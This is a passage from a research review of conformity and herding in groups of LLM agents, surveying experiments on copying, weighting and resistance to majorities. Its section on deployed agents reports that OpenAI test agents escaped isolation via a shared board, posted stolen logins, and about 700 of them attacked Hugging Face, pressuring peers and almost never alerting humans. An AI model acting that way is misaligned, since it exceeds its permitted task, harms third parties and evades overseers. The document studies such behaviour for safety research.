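El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 copies of one model, on political statements and on competition mathematics problems with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each agent had its own persona or, for the mathematics, a worked solution to a different problem. Over eight rounds, agents sent an opinion and one supporting reason to their neighbours in a network. The prompt specified which neighbours they tended to agree or disagree with.

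The researchers fitted the strength of these influences, which they call couplings, to groups answering one set of questions, then predicted the opinions of groups answering new questions. Their score gives equal weight to agents that switched and agents that did not, so a rule predicting that no agent ever switches scores 50%. For four models, the fitted rule scored 75% to 86% when predicting an agent's next opinion. It scored 61% to 77% when predicting the whole discussion from only the initial opinions.

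A simpler rule, in which every agent moves towards the group average, scored 54% to 74% at predicting the next opinion. This rule is the study's closest equivalent to anonymous copying. Its weaker performance isn't surprising, since agents heard only from their neighbours and knew which ones they were supposed to disagree with. The experiment doesn't show that an anonymous rule would predict badly when all agents see the same tally.

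In all four models, the couplings were strong enough to make an even split unstable, which corresponds to a β above 1. However, El and colleagues estimated the couplings from groups that were already interacting, so they tested whether the dynamics carry over to new questions, not whether tests of single agents can predict a group. The method also worked for groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with scores of 80% to 82% for predicting the next opinion.

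On the mathematics problems, discussion usually helped. In all four models, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. El and colleagues fitted separate couplings for neighbours with right and wrong answers, and found that a friendly neighbour had 11% to 17% more influence when it was right. Deneubourg's formula cannot represent this difference, because it gives every earlier choice the same weight.

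The extra influence of correct neighbours may not come from better arguments. An agent that reworked the problem and got it right on its own would also appear to have been persuaded by them. The study compares each group with its opinions before any contact, not with agents that reconsidered without messages. In the earlier experiments on Fermi problems, copies that revised alone improved at least as much as copies that read one another's answers.

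### Scores on the four tests

The table scores each study on the four tests from the start of this comparison, then lists the study's controls and the basis of its predictions.

| | Hashemi and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues, 2026 | Flint and colleagues | El and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying steep enough to amplify a lead | Not measured | Yes, for many opinion pairs | No single curve; responses depend on memory | Yes, by a fit to groups |
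| Group size acts as Deneubourg predicts | Not tested | Not tested in whole groups | No | Not tested |
| Replicate runs end differently | Yes | Yes, when bias and early lead nearly cancel | In small groups | Often |
| An early lead lasts | Usually | Yes, inside the boundary | Often in small groups | Usually, but some majorities reverse |
| Equal options | No | No | Equal points, and some neutral word pairs | No |
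| No-copying baseline | Yes | No | First choice with an empty memory | Opinions before contact |
| Right answer | No | No | No | Yes, in mathematics |
| Basis of prediction | None | Single-agent curves | Single-agent probabilities | Fit to groups, tested on new questions |

None of the four studies confirms Deneubourg's prediction about group size. De Marzo and colleagues measured copying curves with lists for 20 to 500 agents, but ran their main experiments with groups of 50. Flint and colleagues varied the actual group size and found agreement at nearly every size. In their game, size mainly changed how predictable the winning word was. For two word pairs, large Llama groups failed to agree, which is the opposite of what a tipping size would produce.

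*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also varied group size, using 10 to 40 GPT-4o mini agents to discuss a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. Conformity stayed between 55% and 65%, with no trend as groups grew. But the prompt told the opponents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", which may have mattered more than the number of agents.

De Marzo and colleagues' 70–30 starts show how to run replicate tests without equal options. An experimenter can start each group near the point where its early lead and shared bias cancel. Groups whose copies follow the majority should then end on different sides in different runs, as some of the Gemma groups did, whereas groups whose copies ignore one another would not.

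### What memoryless agents and one-line votes leave out

De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory and cast one-line votes, so they couldn't defend a position, notice that they had changed their minds or ask why the others disagreed. In the song experiment, each agent acted once, so it couldn't withdraw a recommendation after seeing what followed. These designs resemble software that passes only counts or labels between agents, and are a weaker guide to agents that keep notes and check their work.

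Memory may not reduce herding, because an agent that sees its own last vote may hold on to a correct answer or to one it copied earlier. In Flint and colleagues' game, neutral agents need memory to develop a group preference.

Letting agents give reasons doesn't necessarily prevent herding either. When Flint and colleagues let agents send short justifications for their words, neutral copies still developed a shared preference, which was still stronger in larger groups. But a justification for an arbitrary word gives the listener little to check. A reason for an answer to a mathematics problem can expose an error, so exchanging such reasons gives a group a way to abandon an early mistake that it wouldn't have if it saw only a tally.

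The political discussions in *Physics of Agents* had no such check. Groups running on three of the four models drifted to the right as they exchanged reasons, even though El and colleagues had not told them to move in either direction.

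## Experiments that weight some AI agents more than others

In theory, herding stops when agents rely less on one another, but not when they merely pay more attention to some agents than to others. To test this, an experimenter would give individual copies different weights, let them choose between equal options and compare them with a group in which every copy counts equally. No experiment seems to have done all of this, but several have changed one kind of weight, usually on questions with a right answer. Their results suggest that agents often don't use the weights engineers set, a practical problem that the theory leaves out.

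### An agent's own judgement against its neighbours'

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In the main experiments, all seven agents ran on the same model, which was GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent gave an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short justification. It then read its neighbours' reports and answered again, for up to ten rounds.

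After each round, a program recalculates every agent's answer. It multiplies the agent's own confidence by a self-weight α and each neighbour's by 1 − α, then calculates what share of the total comes from agents that answered "false". If the share is at least one half, the agent's answer becomes "false".

Suppose an agent answers "true" with confidence 0.8. Four of its six neighbours answer "false" and two answer "true", all with confidence 0.6. With a self-weight of 0.75, the weight behind "false" is 0.25 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the total weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 6 × 0.6 = 1.5. The share for "false" is 0.4, so the agent keeps its answer. With a self-weight of 0.5, that share is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55, and the agent switches.

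A self-weight of 0.75 therefore makes the agent's own vote count three times as much as each neighbour's. With six equally confident neighbours, that is one third of the total weight, not three quarters. These are the results for GPT-4o when every agent could see all the others.

| Self-weight | Own vote relative to one neighbour's | Accuracy | Rounds until unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74% | 5.8 |
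| 0.25 | one third | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 85% | 3.4 |
| 1 | neighbours don't count | 80% | 2.9 |
| No weights or confidence scores | – | 76% | 5.0 |

Accuracy was highest at a self-weight of 0.75 for all three models, whatever the number of neighbours. Groups with denser networks agreed sooner. At that self-weight, GPT-4o groups took 5.1 rounds to agree when each agent had two neighbours and 3.4 when it had six. Denser groups were also more accurate on average, although Han and colleagues found more confident errors in dense groups with low self-weights.

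The last column of the table is puzzling because Han and colleagues call agents with a self-weight of 1 fully independent, yet groups of these agents became unanimous fastest, for every model and every number of neighbours. They write that lower self-weights can speed up consensus, but their results show the reverse.

Supposedly independent agents could agree because the prompts show every agent its neighbours' answers, confidence scores and justifications before it answers again, whatever its self-weight. A self-weight of 1 only stops the program from overruling the agent afterwards. To make the agents independent, the experimenters would have had to remove this information from the prompts.

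The program may even slow agreement when the self-weight is low. Suppose the group is split 4–3 and the self-weight is 0. Each member of the larger camp sees three neighbours on each side, so it may switch, while each member of the smaller camp sees a 4–2 majority against it and will probably switch. The two camps can then exchange members without getting closer to agreement.

It is also unclear why the groups without weights agreed later than the others. With a self-weight of 1, the program returns the agent's own latest answer, as it would without weights. If the prompts were otherwise the same, the only difference is that agents in the unweighted groups saw no confidence scores. Those scores might have made the other groups agree sooner, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

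There are also reasons to doubt the accuracy gains. In another arrangement, six agents each answered once and reported to a central agent without seeing anyone else's answer, so the self-weight shouldn't have affected them. But for Llama, their accuracy rose from 62% at a self-weight of 0 to 80% at 0.75, a larger rise than the central agent's, which went from 66% to 80%. Something other than the weight must have differed between the runs. The paper also reports an average agreement of 0.55, which is impossible under its definition because the larger camp among seven agents always has at least four members, a share of 0.57.

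One of the wrong decisions is informative regardless of how reliable the averages are. Seven agents judged the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly answered "false", with more confidence than the three that answered "true", but by round three all seven had agreed on "true". A group that amplified its early lead would have got this right, and so would the program's formula if it had used only the first answers. The agents seem to have been persuaded by the explanation that spiders head for the nearest cover, and Deneubourg's formula has no way to represent an explanation.

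### Who the others are

Anonymous copying depends only on the number of votes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether AI agents also respond to who cast the votes. They used 12 open-weight models and nine tasks, including science questions and logic puzzles. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly alone, then asked the model each question again, with the same wrong answer from seven other participants shown above the question. The researchers wrote those answers, so within each comparison the votes were identical and only the labels saying who cast them changed.

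Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often they switched when a label described the seven participants as members of the model's own group or of another group.

| Label | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant or human participant | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
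| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The result for a model's own family is the most relevant to copies, but it is uncertain. Ten of the 12 models followed participants labelled as their own family more than unlabelled ones, but the average rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The rise is significant (p = 0.002) if Llama 3.2 3B is excluded. That model copied far more than any other when there were no labels, and copied less under every label. The decision to exclude it looks like one made after seeing the results. Models followed participants labelled GPT less than unlabelled ones, and that drop was significant with all 12 models included.

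Copies of one model belong to the same group by two of these standards, since they are all AI agents and all from the same family. They will probably follow each other slightly more if the software identifies them this way than if it gives no label, and considerably more than if it labels the others as a different model. The odds of switching were about 2.6 times as high for the model's own family as for GPT, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 in the majority force β in the tanh formula. This conversion is rough because the rates are averages over many models and questions, but a difference of that size could move a group across the herding threshold.

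It is also the opposite of what inference predicts, since a vote from another copy gives an agent less information than a vote from an unrelated model. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned from human writing to favour their own group.

Han and colleagues similarly found that a central agent running on GPT-4o agreed with 88% of the GPT-4o agents that reported to it but only 76% of the Llama agents. They take this as a sign that agents are more receptive to reasoning like their own. But copies tend to give the same answer anyway, so a shared bias could produce the same gap without any extra trust.

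Psychologists have found that people copy a wrong majority much less if even one other person gives the right answer. When Soffer and colleagues changed one of the seven unlabelled answers to the right one, the average rate of switching rose slightly, from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models switched slightly less, but some smaller ones switched more. When the answers were labelled, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 21.4% of the time if an answer from outside the group was correct, compared with 16.7% if the majority was unanimous. An engineer who adds one different model to correct a group of copies could therefore make the copies more likely to repeat their mistake, at least if the software labels the added model.

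Most of these effects depend on agents answering immediately. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, they followed an unlabelled wrong majority 6.7% of the time, half as often as when they answered immediately. They followed a wrong majority labelled as their own group 8.1% of the time on average, and one labelled as another group 5.6% of the time. Neither rate was significantly different from 6.7%. An outsider who gave the correct answer no longer made the models' answers worse.

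### Weights in a network

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues ran the closest experiment to one with unequal weights among copies, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They connected 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, in mostly random networks and had them discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. They prompted some agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% and others to give it 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored every statement on a scale from against to in favour.

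The researchers compared the outcome with the repeated averaging that Golub and Jackson studied, in which a group settles on the average of its starting opinions, weighted by each agent's influence. An agent that keeps 80% of its attention for itself gives the others half as much as one that keeps 60%, so it should have twice the influence if the two are otherwise similar.

The groups usually reached agreement, but their final opinions differed from the forecast by about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted outcomes into against, neutral and in favour, the forecast was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The topic affected the outcome more than the starting opinions did. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour often turned against it. Groups discussing veganism drifted towards approval.

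The model with a shared bias h can predict this drift, but repeated averaging can't, because it has no term for a preference that all the agents share.

The weights did predict how fast the groups agreed. Under repeated averaging, each round eventually multiplies the remaining disagreement by the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. For 20 fully connected agents that each give themselves 80% of the weight, that eigenvalue is 0.79, so disagreement halves in about three rounds. At 90%, it takes about six. The measured halving times closely matched these predictions across networks with different weights.

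So the weights affected the speed of agreement much more than its direction. This result is compatible with the eigenvalue argument about unequal attention but doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't compare equal weights with unequal ones and the models were not neutral on the topics.

When Yazici and colleagues removed the percentage weights from the prompts but still described some agents as self-confident and others as open-minded, the final spread of opinions doubled from 0.083 to 0.165. Perhaps the percentages led the agents to treat a discussion as an averaging exercise. Setting weights in a prompt may therefore increase agreement simply because the prompt mentions them.

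### Naming an expert

If one agent knows more than the others, the group should give it more weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether agents do this when told to. In one task, teams of four ranked 15 items by usefulness after a shipwreck. Only one agent received the explanations behind the official ranking. Some teams were all Claude 3.5 Haiku or all GPT-4o mini, so their members were copies that differed only in what they had read.

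After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings had 56% more error than the expert's own ranking. Teams that knew who the expert was and had instructions to defer to it had 59% more error. In a similar task about survival on the moon, the corresponding figures were 79% and 82%. Naming the expert helped more in a third task, about choosing a student president, but the excess error was still 74%. In the transcripts, agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams whose agents did this more often tended to do worse.

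The problem grew as team size increased from two to eight. That would happen if the agents gave everyone roughly equal weight whatever the prompt said, since the expert's share of the discussion shrinks as others join. The same habit helped when one agent had instructions to sabotage the ranking, because the others diluted its influence too and the result hardly suffered.

The agents seem able to recognise who is reliable, so their difficulty seems to lie elsewhere. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models read a record of earlier exchanges with four other agents and had to identify the most reliable one. On hard science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked the right agent more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

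More forceful instructions might work better. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a prompt that gives each agent a trust score based on its past answers and instructs the others to follow the agents with the highest scores, "not democratic majority". The past scores of true copies differ mostly by chance, so this prompt would concentrate influence on the copies that happened to score well.

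### Giving one copy a role

An engineer can also give one copy the authority to act whether or not the others listen to it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this in software teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below a limit, but it was impossible to do both.

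With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

The researchers then had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to edit any file. With a safety lead, the share of cases caught rose 26 percentage points on average across models, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the copies review each other's work.

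The safety lead helped less reliably in other tasks. In the sepsis task, its effects on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7 were uneven, and when teams built a news recommender, it helped inconsistently on its own. Combining it with a written specification worked more reliably in both tasks.

This probably doesn't show that a leader prevents herding, because the programmers had no votes to copy. Each worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program or to fix the harm they found. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that changes in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. The lead makes sure that an agent checks the whole program, but as another copy of the same model, it may miss whatever the model tends to miss. The study couldn't detect such errors because it judged success against the behaviour of a single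 agent running on that model.

### Weighted votes in practice

Agents can't ignore vote weights as they can instructions, because a program applies the weights after the agents have answered. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli weighted the votes of nine different models by their accuracy on other questions. Compared with a simple majority, this raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on one set of questions and left it unchanged on three others.

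Kohli blames correlated errors, but the weights were also too similar to have much effect. On the first set, the judges were right between 64% and 72% of the time. If each vote is weighted by the judge's accuracy, the four best judges' votes total 2.78 and the other five total 3.30, so the weights can break a tie but can't overturn five votes that agree. Even with log-odds weights, the four best would have almost exactly the same total weight as the other five.

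*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that for independent voters who are only slightly better than chance, the advantage of log-odds weights over a simple majority is proportional to the variance of the voters' accuracies. That variance is zero for copies with the same information.

Track records can also be misleading when nobody knows the right answers. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges' answers agree, and it lowered accuracy on the first set to 70.7%. Judges that share an error agree with one another, so such a method can overrate their reliability. That risk should be greater with a group of copies.

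Confidence is a more promising weight for copies because it can vary between answers even when the copies have the same overall accuracy. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks and weighted each answer by the model's stated confidence. Weighting beat a simple majority, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. However, the prompt for the simple majority didn't ask about confidence, and asking might have improved the answers themselves. The researchers could have checked this by also taking a simple majority of the answers given with stated confidence.

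Weighting copies by confidence can correct a shared error only if the copies that are right are noticeably more confident than those that are wrong. On a question that 40% of copies get right, their average weight must be more than 1.5 times that of the others. That ratio may be hard to reach when the question misleads the model.

Another approach is to give each family of models a single vote, so that a large family can't dominate. According to *Hidden Clones* (2026), this helps when families differ in size, their members share errors and every family is right more than half the time. A group made up entirely of copies would have one vote, whatever its size. But models in the same family don't always share more errors than unrelated models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) compared pairs of models that were both wrong. Pairs with a common origin gave the same wrong answer 10.3 percentage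 points more often than independent errors would produce, and unrelated pairs 11.6 points more often.

The same paper shows that a program becomes more overconfident when it treats repeated answers from one model as separate evidence. When the program counted all eight answers from each model at full weight, its verdicts averaged 99% confidence, but only 77% were right. When it counted each set of eight as one piece of evidence, average confidence fell to 92% and accuracy barely changed.

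Learned weights can help when the voters differ. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a simple majority vote among several models chose a plausible falsehood on 36% of the questions designed to elicit one, while a trained system for combining their answers did so on 26%.

### What it costs to resist a majority

An agent that ignores everyone would get a perfect score in all the experiments on wrong majorities, because they don't test whether it accepts correction. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models with groups of scripted peers and measured both resistance and receptivity. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when the peers unanimously give a wrong one, and receptivity is how often it abandons a wrong answer when they unanimously give the right one.

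On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, four wrong peers made the models replace 23% of their right answers with the peers' answer. On short factual questions without options, the figure was 71%. Models copied their peers most in subjects where they were least accurate.

Hussain and Nielbo then tested five prompts meant to reduce copying while the model still answered immediately. Every prompt that significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. Reflection, the strongest earlier method, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. The researchers wrote a prompt of their own that favoured neither the majority nor the model's first answer and asked for a specific reason before any change. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

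Whether that trade-off helps copies depends on how likely they are to answer the question correctly. Suppose an agent and four other copies first answer a two-option question alone, and each is right with probability p. The agent is right and the other four wrong with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The reverse has probability (1 − p)p⁴. If p = 0.7, the agent is the only one wrong about 13 times as often as it is the only one right. If p = 0.4, it is the only one right more than three times as often as it is the only one wrong. With Reflection's gain and loss on MMLU, the prompt would raise accuracy after one revision only if p were below about 0.45. So it would help on questions the model usually gets wrong and lower accuracy on most others, and the agent usually can't tell which kind it has.

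Peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers that only gave the answer, while peers that added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive on MMLU. These results make it less likely that confidence scores alone sped up agreement in Han and colleagues' groups, whose agents also read justifications.

Hussain and Nielbo found that making one of the four peers correct reduced copying on MMLU from 23% to 15%, whereas Soffer and colleagues found no average benefit from one correct peer. These results may not conflict, because Soffer and colleagues used one correct peer among seven, and half of their models were smaller than any that Hussain and Nielbo used.

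Having the models write out their reasoning before answering was the only method that improved both measures, and it did so only on some questions. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it did not significantly change either measure. On a harder science test, where the models' own derivations were often wrong, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other prompts did.

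## Records of deployed agents

Outside conformity experiments, agents see each other's choices while working on other tasks, so they are less likely to suspect that their conformity is being tested, and their choices can have serious consequences. But nobody controlled the conditions in which these records were made. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

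### How the attack spread

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended them to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. The investigation was for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

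No person directed the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. So most were copies, although they had different tasks and time limits.

On July 9, the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone could get into a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. Another agent found working logins the next day and posted them. Early on July 11, when about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part, the same agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent did the same and posted instructions. A third dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds more switched to the effort during the day. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined, though some may have joined only briefly.

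A few agents refused. One called the attack malicious and stayed out, and another kept going but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The scorer is the program that marks the test.

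| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are accurate, most agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful. No category covers joining because many others had, but one agent came close to giving that reason: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents may also be influenced by how many others have joined without writing it down.

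Some agents put direct pressure on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its instructions didn't cover harming Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. In separate projects, recruiters pressed agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests. When one agent tried to delay, they told it to "please honor commit".

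Soffer and colleagues cite the incident as an example of strong pressure to conform to a group's norms. In most of the documented cases, however, one agent made a specific request of another, which is different from an agent being influenced by the size of a majority. Deneubourg's formula has no term for a request. Requests could also hold agents back. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner and asked for consent or a veto, another vetoed the proposal as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

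### Would the copies have chosen alike anyway?

Several facts support the rival explanation that each of these agents would have joined regardless of how many others had, because they shared a model, a goal and a piece of news.

The agents on the board were not a random sample of those taking the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. The copies on the board were persistent and stuck on the same kind of problem, so a proposal that appealed to one would probably appeal to most.

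Agents had done similar things before this board existed. In May, during a training run, an agent used an exposed login to search Hugging Face for a file it needed for its task. Agents in training had also built message boards, one of which OpenAI unknowingly erased when it rebuilt the affected system in early July. Within two days of OpenAI restarting its tests, agents had built two more. The agent that built the second of these, which became the main board, didn't know about the first. This repetition suggests that the agents share a disposition. Training probably strengthened it, since OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication, and the research model's training was partly meant to improve collaboration.

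A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This may be the clearest sign of a shared disposition. The agents could hardly have copied this inaction from a visible majority, because there was no vote on it and almost none of them raised the subject.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief, drawn from the published description of ExploitGym, that the scorer would check how they had obtained the secret string the test asked for. Many already had the string but had obtained it by a shortcut, so they expected to fail. Much of the attack was an attempt to learn about this check, but OpenAI's version didn't have one, so these agents could have passed by handing in the string.

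Any copy that read the description could have made this mistake alone, and it then spread to others through the board. It was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the others didn't learn how the answer had scored. Similarly, the caterpillars could not tell from a trail what earlier ones had found. The agents did drop another mistaken theory, that memory errors were making their machines restart, after several reported restarts with no shortage of memory.

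### What would separate the two explanations

The attack's rapid growth is weak evidence of copying. Suppose each remaining agent was equally likely to hear of the breakthrough at any moment until it did, waited an hour on average, and joined on hearing the news. Participation would rise from 20% to 90% in about two hours, even if no agent's decision depended on what the others were doing.

The order of joining is more informative. In that example, joining is fastest at the start and then slows, whereas copying would make it speed up as more agents took part. The busiest hour actually began more than three hours after the breakthrough, which fits copying better. But the news spread through reposts, which would also delay the peak. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, but their median error was about 12 seconds where they could check.

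To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know what each agent had read. If agents copy one another, an agent that reads an announcement after hundreds of others have joined should be more likely to join than one that reads the same announcement when few have. But the later agent would also find better tools and more proof that the attack worked, so it would have more reason to join even if it cared only about its own task.

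Wijk and colleagues matched many messages to the agents that read them, which let them trace how a smaller idea spread. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox, a section of the board for messages addressed to that agent, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a seven-minute-old mailbox and made its own on the same pattern. Someone who only counted mailboxes might have mistaken the second for a copy of the first. Applied to the attack, the same method could show which agents had read the announcement, which had received a request, and which had mainly seen others taking part.

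Comparable copies that never found the board would provide the missing no-copying baseline. Many tasks probably had such copies, because tens of thousands of agents worked on 898 tasks. But Wijk and colleagues received transcripts selected for signs of the board or the attack. The comparison would also have to account for persistence, since the agents that searched hardest were more likely to find the board.

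Even a perfect match would measure the effect of the whole board, including the logins and instructions on it. Isolating copying would require giving some agents the same information with no sign of how many others were using it. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues could separate the two effects because every agent had access to the lyrics and only the counts differed.

### A social network of agents

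Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every user is an AI agent. People write a short description of each agent's character, and the platform then runs the agent without further direction. The agent posts, replies and follows others, and it has a memory of its past actions. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that the agents ran on ChatGPT soon after the launch. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) describes a pool of models in use between May 2023 and April 2024. The agents therefore weren't all copies of one agent, and people had deliberately given them different characters.

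*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by about 32,000 agents. Agents that follow each other might post alike because they were already similar or because they influence each other, so the researchers measured similarity both when a connection formed and afterwards. Agents were 1.9 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones, which shows selection. Similarity between connected agents then rose about sixfold over a year. This also happened among 4,805 agents that had no written description, so fading descriptions can't fully explain the rise.

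Hashemi and Macy describe the rise as consistent with influence, but agents that never connected might have become more alike too. In the same study, the agents' posts became easier to distinguish from human ones over time, which could mean that all the agents were drifting towards a common style. If the platform changed the underlying model, many agents would shift together. Connections that last a year may also be unusual, because agents can stop following accounts that no longer resemble them.

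Shared bias is also a plausible explanation for the political imbalance among the agents. Of those whose posts had an identifiable political leaning, 7,185 leaned liberal and 943 conservative. A preference in the underlying models could produce that imbalance without any copying, and so could the descriptions people wrote.

Fadaei and colleagues tried harder to separate influence from similarity. They had a language model score how masculine or feminine each agent's writing was each week, from 0 to 100, and tested whether an agent's score moved towards the previous week's average among the accounts it followed. Their calculation removed each agent's stable tendencies and any change that affected all agents in the same week, such as a change of model. Similar agents tend to follow each other, so the researchers also used instrumental variables, which rely only on variation in the followed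 accounts' scores that should not affect the follower in any other way.

The study found evidence of both selection and influence. This is stronger evidence of imitation than growing similarity alone, though a trending topic that reached only one cluster of accounts could look like influence. The findings don't show herding in Deneubourg's sense, because moving towards an average doesn't amplify a majority, and a score for writing style isn't a choice between options.

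### Why the records don't give a copying curve

To plot a copying curve from such records, a researcher would need to see agents make the same choice at many levels of popularity, with everything else unchanged. During the attack on Hugging Face, popularity, proof of success and the supply of tools all rose together, and the events happened only once. The attack also ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' opinions. Early on July 12 a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. We therefore cannot tell whether the group would have continued the attack after it failed to produce what most of them had joined to find.
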